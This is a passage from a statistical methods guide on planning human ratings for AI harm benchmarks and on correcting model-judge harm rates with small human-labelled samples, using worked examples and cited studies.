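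Each further rating of an item also adds less than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few votes predict a panel's votes in three datasets. The first vote reduced the prediction error about three times as much as the second. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer.

### When five to ten ratings are too few

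In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulator for numerical scores, fitted to seven datasets. Their main measure was the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's score for an item and the average human score. They conclude that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the mean absolute error required at least 25 ratings per item.

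The necessary budget and the best K both depend heavily on how different the models are. When the worse model's average score for each item was off by a random amount of up to 0.1, the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings, and the best K was 100 for six of the seven datasets. When it was off by up to 0.2, budgets of 200 to 10,000 ratings were enough, and a single rating per item worked best for the dataset of hateful comments.

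Homan and colleagues also tested a measure that counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average. They report that it benefits more from extra items, because a small change in an item's average seldom changes which model is closer. Their tables support this for the larger difference between models, but for the smaller one, the best K was again 100 for six of the seven datasets.

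Both simulators treat a person's ratings of different items as unrelated. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the assumption would suit a large pool in which each person rates at most one item. Safety benchmarks with six clinicians do not fit that description. When Pandita and colleagues tracked raters across items, as the previous section described, the necessary budgets rose, and the best K for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES.

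In the DICES simulation, one panel rates every item, so K and R are the same number and raising K is the only way to add people. The rise in K therefore doesn't show that each item needs 100 ratings. A team planning a new benchmark can choose K and R separately.

### Planning a harm benchmark with 3,000 ratings

Suppose a team wants to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses, and has 3,000 ratings left after a pilot. In the pilot, ten people all labelled the same 40 responses and called 20% of them harmful. A standard analysis of variance gives three "mean squares":

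- raters: 0.47 (40 times the variance of the ten raters' harm rates)
- items: 0.87 (10 times the variance of the 40 responses' average labels)
- rest: 0.07 (the variation that neither explains)

From these the team can work out the three variances:

V(rest) = 0.07

V(raters) = (0.47 − 0.07) / 40 = 0.01

V(items) = (0.87 − 0.07) / 10 = 0.08

So raters' harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, or 10 points. This is a rough estimate because it comes from ten people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 19 points.

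If everyone does an equal share of the work, the variance of the harm rate is

V(items)/N + V(raters)/R + V(rest)/(N × K)

This is the formula from the previous section, adjusted for designs in which no rater rates every item. Its last term is the same for every design because N × K is always 3,000. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Design (N × K) | Fewest possible people (R = K) | R = 30 | R = 100 |
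|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 3 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 300 × 10 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 × 30 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The design with 30 ratings per item looks best in the first column only because it requires the team to hire 30 people. If the team hires 30 people for every design, the order reverses and 1,000 × 3 is best. Hiring 30 people instead of 3 for that design cuts the standard error by almost two thirds without adding any ratings.

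For a harm rate alone, 3,000 × 1 would be slightly better still, at 2.0 points with 30 people. But it would give the team no way to measure agreement. It also assumes that new items are free. If writing a prompt and generating a response costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per item is about

K = √(c × V(rest) / V(items))

With c = 10 this gives √8.75, or about 3. The habit of collecting three ratings can therefore be sensible when items are expensive.

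Other uses of the labels favour more ratings per item. If 40% of people would call a response harmful, the standard error of that estimated share is 28 percentage points with three ratings, 15 with ten and 9 with thirty. A team that wants to publish how contested each response is should choose 300 items with 10 ratings each, or 100 items with 30.

The number of ratings per item can also decide whether a model judge passes a test against human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for such a test, because judges that pass with 300 usually pass with about 100. It uses three ratings per item, but in six cases, all close to the pass mark, a judge failed with three ratings and passed with ten.

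The team can vary K across responses. It could have 2,000 responses rated once and a random 100 rated by ten people each, for the same total of 3,000 ratings. If 30 people share the work equally, the standard error of the harm rate is 2.0 points, and the team can use the 100 shared responses to measure how much raters agree.

### How many people to train

Training costs money, which is the usual reason for keeping a team small. Suppose training one person costs as much as 60 ratings, and the whole budget is worth 4,500 ratings. The team could train 25 people and buy 3,000 single ratings, for a standard error of 2.1 points. It could also train 50 people and buy only 1,500 ratings, and the standard error would fall to 1.7. With one rating per response, the best workload per person is

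√(training cost × (V(items) + V(rest)) / V(raters)) = √(60 × 0.15 / 0.01) = 30 ratings

Training more people is worthwhile even though each would spend twice as long in training as at work, because raters differ in strictness and extra ratings from the same person don't average out that difference. If the pilot had found a standard deviation of 3 points between raters instead of 10, the best workload would be 100 ratings per person. Clear guidelines that bring raters closer together therefore reduce the number of people a team has to train.

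### Decision studies

Researchers in educational testing have planned exams this way for decades, using what they call generalizability theory. A *generalizability study* estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, as in the pilot. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, as in the table of three designs.

Exams compare students, so the usual result is a coefficient like the ICC, with students instead of items. In a benchmark, the models take the students' place. If models' true harm rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds an error of 2.5 points to each model's position relative to the others, the coefficient is

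5² / (5² + 2.5²) = 0.80

Strictness that affects all the models equally doesn't count as error here. To estimate this error, the pilot has to include several models, all rated by the same people.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two experienced raters and seven AI models scored four pieces of writing by each of 30 students of Chinese. The researchers then used decision studies to predict how reliability would change with different numbers of tasks and raters. The human raters' scores were more reliable overall than the AI models' scores, and combining the two improved reliability.

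A prediction for a larger human panel is very uncertain when it rests on the differences between two people. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, a 2025 study with two human raters and 21 medical students, says it couldn't separate the sources of error because its sample was small. For a benchmark, a pilot with ten people and 40 items is much more useful than one with two people and 200 items, although both take 400 ratings.

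### When raters are scarce or ratings are slow

Some teams can't hire 30 raters, perhaps because only five specialists have permission to read a set of responses about biological weapons. With the variances from the pilot, 500 single ratings from these five give a standard error of 4.8 points, and 3,000 give 4.5. The other 2,500 ratings would expose the specialists to far more dangerous or distressing text and reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points. The team should stop early and report that its result depends on five people. The extra ratings would help more in a comparison of models, where most of the effect of the raters' strictness cancels out.

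When experts are scarce, Riley and colleagues recommend rating each item once and giving every rater the same workload. In their simulations of machine translation studies, rating documents once consistently produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The evidence for equal workloads is weaker, since they helped for English–German but not for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues also had only three ratings per document, and they studied rankings rather than the scores of single systems.

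Single ratings don't show how far raters agree, but a small overlap does. For English–German, Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters through seven groups of documents:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E | D, E, F | E, F, G | F, G, A | G, A, B |

A and D never rate the same document, but both share documents with C, so a statistical model can still compare their strictness. For English–Chinese, one trio rated half the documents and another trio rated the rest, so nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the raters' strictness or the quality of the translations. The nested design from the previous section has the same problem. Rotation makes the analysis harder because the three resampling schemes of Pandita and colleagues don't cover overlapping groups, though the crossed random-effects model from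 the previous section does.

Rotation also suits interpretability research, where studying one feature can take ten minutes. Five people with six hours each can produce 180 ratings. If each pair of neighbours in a ring (A and B, B and C, and so on back to A) shares six features, 30 features get two ratings and another 120 get one. The study covers 150 features instead of 180, but it has 30 pairs of ratings to check whether the judgments depend on who made them. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of agreement, but most early studies of sparse autoencoders had no paired ratings.

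Teams that want majority labels can save ratings by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. A third vote can't change a 2–0 result, so the labels are the same as if three people had rated every item. For the mixture of 400 clear and 100 contested responses from section 1, two raters disagree on about 86 of the 500. The team pays for about 1,086 ratings instead of 1,500, which reduces the amount of harmful text its reviewers read by 28%. It must calculate agreement from the first two ratings only, because the third ratings all come from disputed items.

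*Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many ratings per item but acknowledges that groups with little funding may not be able to afford this. It suggests using existing datasets to learn which kinds of raters disagree on which kinds of items, then collecting extra ratings for those items. They would no longer be a random sample, so a team using this approach has to give them less weight when it calculates an overall harm rate.

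## Using a small human sample to correct a model judge

A model judge can label a million responses, but a team can learn how often it is wrong only by comparing its labels with human ones, and the team may have only a hundred of those. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that teams without any human labels account only for the chance variation in their sample and ignore their uncertainty about the judge.

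### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge that sorts responses into harmful and harmless has two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is θ, then

flagged rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

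Rogan and Gladen described this approach for medical screening tests in 1978. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 responses. People have labelled 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, which put the TPR at 0.80 and the FPR at 0.05. The corrected harm rate is

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093

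or 9.3%. The uncorrected 12% has a 95% margin of only 0.6 points, but this ignores the judge's errors. For the corrected rate, Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance

[f(1 − f)/M + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

where f is the flagged rate, M the number of judged responses, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of human-labelled harmful and harmless responses. The margin comes to 7.5 points, so the harm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

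| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| flagged rate, from 10,000 responses | 0.000011 | 1% |
| TPR, from 50 harmful responses | 0.000028 | 3% |
| FPR, from 50 harmless responses | 0.000781 | 95% |

The harmless cases matter most because about 9,070 of the 10,000 responses are harmless. Raising the FPR by one point adds 91 false flags, while a one-point change in the TPR changes the number of flags by only 9. Judging a million responses instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only from 7.5 points to 7.4, whereas labelling 500 harmless responses instead of 50 would reduce it to 2.8.

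With so few cases, a single label can move the result by more than two points. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of the 50 harmless responses, the corrected rate is 10.5%. It falls to 8.1% with 3 false flags and to zero with 6. A judge whose real FPR is 5% would wrongly flag 6 or more of the 50 about 4% of the time.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the benchmark as on the validation set. This assumption fails for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, where using the validation figures to correct the 11.08% unsafe rate would give −59%.

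### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate the two error rates. People label a random sample of n responses, and the judge labels both those and N others. The estimate is

(judge's average on the N others) + (average of human label − judge label on the n)

If people call 10 of the 100 human-labelled responses harmful and the judge flags 13, the judge's rate is 3 percentage points too high on that sample. If the judge flags 12% of the 10,000 others, the corrected estimate for them is 12% − 3% = 9%.

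*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size. The correction in the previous section has no such guarantee, because it divides one uncertain number by another. However, PPI needs a random sample of the responses the benchmark scores, whereas the correction can use a sample that is deliberately half harmful, as long as its harmful and harmless cases are each typical of their kind.

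PPI's variance is

V(judge) / N + V(judge − human) / n

as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain. With a poor judge, the second term can exceed the variance of the human labels alone. A weighted version mixes the PPI estimate with the plain human average. With the best weight it is never worse than the human average, but the team has to estimate that weight, which adds noise when labels are few.

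The table compares the methods for the judge in the example, a true harm rate of 9.3% and 100 human labels.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| correction, 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses | 7.5 |
| correction, 100 random responses | 6.4 |
| human labels alone, 100 random responses | 5.7 |
| PPI, 100 random responses | 5.0 |
| PPI with the best weight, 100 random responses | 4.2 |

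The correction does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to assess the judge, and discards their direct count of harmful responses among 100 random ones. Finding 50 harmful responses at a harm rate of 9.3% would also require people to label about 540 random responses, and those labels alone would give the harm rate to within 2.5 points.

### How many human labels a judge can save

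The saving depends on the correlation ρ between human and judge labels. With unlimited judge labels, n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

In the example ρ² is 0.45, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give as precise an estimate as 182 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed the limit set by this correlation, and that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

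For a safety benchmark, the condition means that the judge is wrong at least as often as the model is harmful. At most half of the judge's flags are then correct, which keeps ρ² at or below 0.5. A judge therefore saves fewer human labels as models get safer. With the same error rates as before, adding the judge gives 100 human labels the precision of about 245 when the harm rate is 30%, and of 122 when it is 2%.

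Savings in practice are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, and rarely saw a saving of more than half, and only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings of answers to occupational tasks. Adding the judges' scores typically left the estimate's standard deviation unchanged (a median ratio of 1.00), and the intervals were wider at every labelling budget. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the human sample was as informative as one about 1.5 times its size.

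Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gives 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with the best mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a separate test with images in its questions. GPT-5.5 did best when it judged the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 89% of the time, and direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many human labels as the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the correction then needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. Weighted PPI would have done better than this correction.

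High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that matches the true labels on a share r of responses can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 1 − r. *Beyond Binary Labels* reported 95.34% agreement for the judge it used to compare 11 models. Even if that rate held for every model, the order of two models would be certain only if they were more than 9.3 points apart, because in the worst case all the judge's errors favour one model and count against the other.

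People can also label more efficiently without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking a random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Checking the same number of answers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large groups. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because people still check a sample from every group.

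### Testing a model against a safety limit

A developer may only need to know whether a model's harm rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a test for this that allows for the judge's errors:

1. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from the human-labelled sample.
2. Convert the limit into the flagged rate the judge would produce for a model exactly at the limit.
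3. Subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR.
4. Certify the model only if its flagged rate is below the result.

For a limit of 15% and the judge in the example, step 2 gives an expected flagged rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 16.25%. Keeping the chance of wrongly certifying a model at the limit to 5% requires a margin of 4.6 percentage points, so the flagged rate must be below 11.7%. The model's flagged rate is 12%, so it fails, even though its corrected harm rate is only 9.3%. It would pass with a limit of 20%. A developer who used the judge's labels without correction could have certified it against a limit of 13%.

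The 5% is approximate. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a model is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare. The test also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both samples and that the team chose the judge using other data.

Whether the test is better than using the human labels alone depends on the gap between the judge's TPR and FPR. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for this, and the judge in the example doesn't meet it when the limit is 15%. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test did considerably better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, but the new test shows the judge's two error rates directly, which helps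 a team choose between judges.

No method performed nearly as well as an ideal test that uses the exact error rates. In the example, knowing those rates exactly would reduce the margin on the harm rate from 7.5 points to 0.8.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts these rates to set bounds. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the harm rate, TPR and FPR that together make all the human and judge labels most probable, with TPR and FPR kept within those bounds.

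The bounds come from the same human labels. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless responses, the method restricts the false positive rate to a 75% interval of about 4% to 12%. More labels narrow the interval. The method assumes the true rates lie inside the bounds, although a 75% interval will fairly often miss the true value.

On toxic comments and a chatbot safety dataset, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods, which is about the same as having 10% more human labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, the same as having about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

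The method accepts some bias in return for less random variation. If the bounds were fixed in the wrong place, the bias would remain however much data the team added. At a harm rate of 9.3%, an error in the FPR biases the estimate about ten times as much as an equal error in the TPR. Shen and colleagues prove these results for error rates fixed at a single value. Their theory doesn't cover the intervals they use in practice, or the use of the same labels for both the bounds and the estimate.

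### Comparing two models

If a team corrects every model's score with the same TPR and FPR, the ranking can't change, because the correction rescales every score in the same way. Suppose the judge flags 12% of model A's responses and 9% of model B's. The corrected rates are 9.3% and 5.3%, and most of the uncertainty about the FPR cancels out of the difference. With 10,000 responses from each model, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of only about 1.3 points.

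But the judge's false positive rate may differ between the two models. If it wrongly flags 8% of A's harmless responses, perhaps because A discusses dangers at length before refusing, A's true harm rate is 5.6% and the gap nearly disappears. Establishing a 3-point difference in false positive rate would take around 500 human-labelled harmless responses from each model, so a hundred labels pooled across all the models can't rule one out.

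Using the judge's answers as the answer key can reverse the ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and a group of models that are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it is wrong. A model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong, so the most accurate model ranks last.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for subjective tasks such as safety, where people disagree. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human labels a team needs, but it also treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

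Choi and colleagues work out in an appendix what happens when people make mistakes. Suppose the true harm rate is 9.3%, and people flag 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. They will call

0.90 × 0.093 + 0.05 × 0.907 = 0.129

or 12.9% of responses harmful. About a third of these labels are false alarms. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its TPR will appear to be 54% instead of 80%, and its FPR 5.8% instead of 5%. The corrected harm rate is then

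(0.12 − 0.058) / (0.537 − 0.058) = 0.129

which is the rate people would have reported if they had labelled everything. The correction has moved the score away from the truth, since the judge's original 12% was closer to 9.3%. PPI would also give 12.9% on average. More labels of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

If the team knew the people's error rates, it could apply the correction a second time:

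(0.129 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.093

To estimate those rates, someone has to establish the true status of some responses in another way, such as careful expert review. The estimates would be uncertain too, which widens the margin again. Without them, as Choi and colleagues note, researchers generally can't work out the true rate from one fallible label per response.

For contested responses, there may be no true rate until someone chooses whose judgment counts. A team can then at best estimate the rate that a wider population of raters would report, and the margin of error again depends on the number of raters (R). Suppose three people share the 100 labels in the PPI example, and the harm rate each rater would report varies across the population with a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin for the wider population then rises from 4.2 points to 7.1, and it would still be 5.7 points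 if the three labelled every response.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Some responses have no single right label, even for one careful rater. The rater may think both "harmful" and "harmless" are defensible for a dark joke but have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing a single choice can lead a team to select the wrong judge, because people and models may settle such cases differently.

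An invented example has 400 clear responses and 100 for which either label is reasonable. When in doubt, people choose "harmful".

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| correct on the clear responses | 360 of 400 | 392 of 400 |
| choice when either label is reasonable | "harmful" | "harmless" |
| agreement with the human labels | 92% | 78% |
| labels that no careful rater would defend | 40 | 8 |

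Ordinary validation favours Judge 1, although it makes five times as many real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, then compare each judge's labels with those sets. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by ordinary validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the sets.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, points out that PPI has the same weakness. If people had to pick one label and tended to choose "harmful" when in doubt, PPI adjusts the judge's score towards that tendency. A team can avoid some of this by adding a third option for responses where both labels are reasonable, then reporting how it decided to count that option.

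### Why averaging several judges is not enough

Different judges can give quite different harm rates for the same responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Four chatbots each answered 36 of its prompts. Three responses were dropped, and three models judged the remaining 141 under several wordings of the instructions.

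| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| choice of judge | 43.8% |
| differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| judges reacting differently to particular responses | 16.7% |
| judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| wording of the instructions in general | under 0.5% |

The three rows that involve judges add up to 73%. Dropping any one judge left the total between 68% and 83%, but three judges are too few for a precise figure. As with human raters, adding responses would do little to reduce the largest source. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

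Averaging judges' verdicts reduces only the errors they don't share. If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses independently, a majority vote wrongly flags only 0.7%. If all three flag the same 5%, perhaps because they react to any mention of a weapon, the majority vote also wrongly flags 5%. Models trained on similar text and similar human preferences may well share such errors.

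With M judges whose errors have a correlation of c, the average is only as good as that of

M / (1 + (M − 1) × c)

independent judges. If c is 0.5, three judges count as 1.5, and 32 count as 1.9. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* mentions this problem, citing work on how a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes.

Messing's breakdown can't detect errors that the judges share, because it measures how much judges differ, not whether they are right. A team that has people label only the responses on which judges disagree will miss these errors too, so people also need to label some responses on which all the judges agree.
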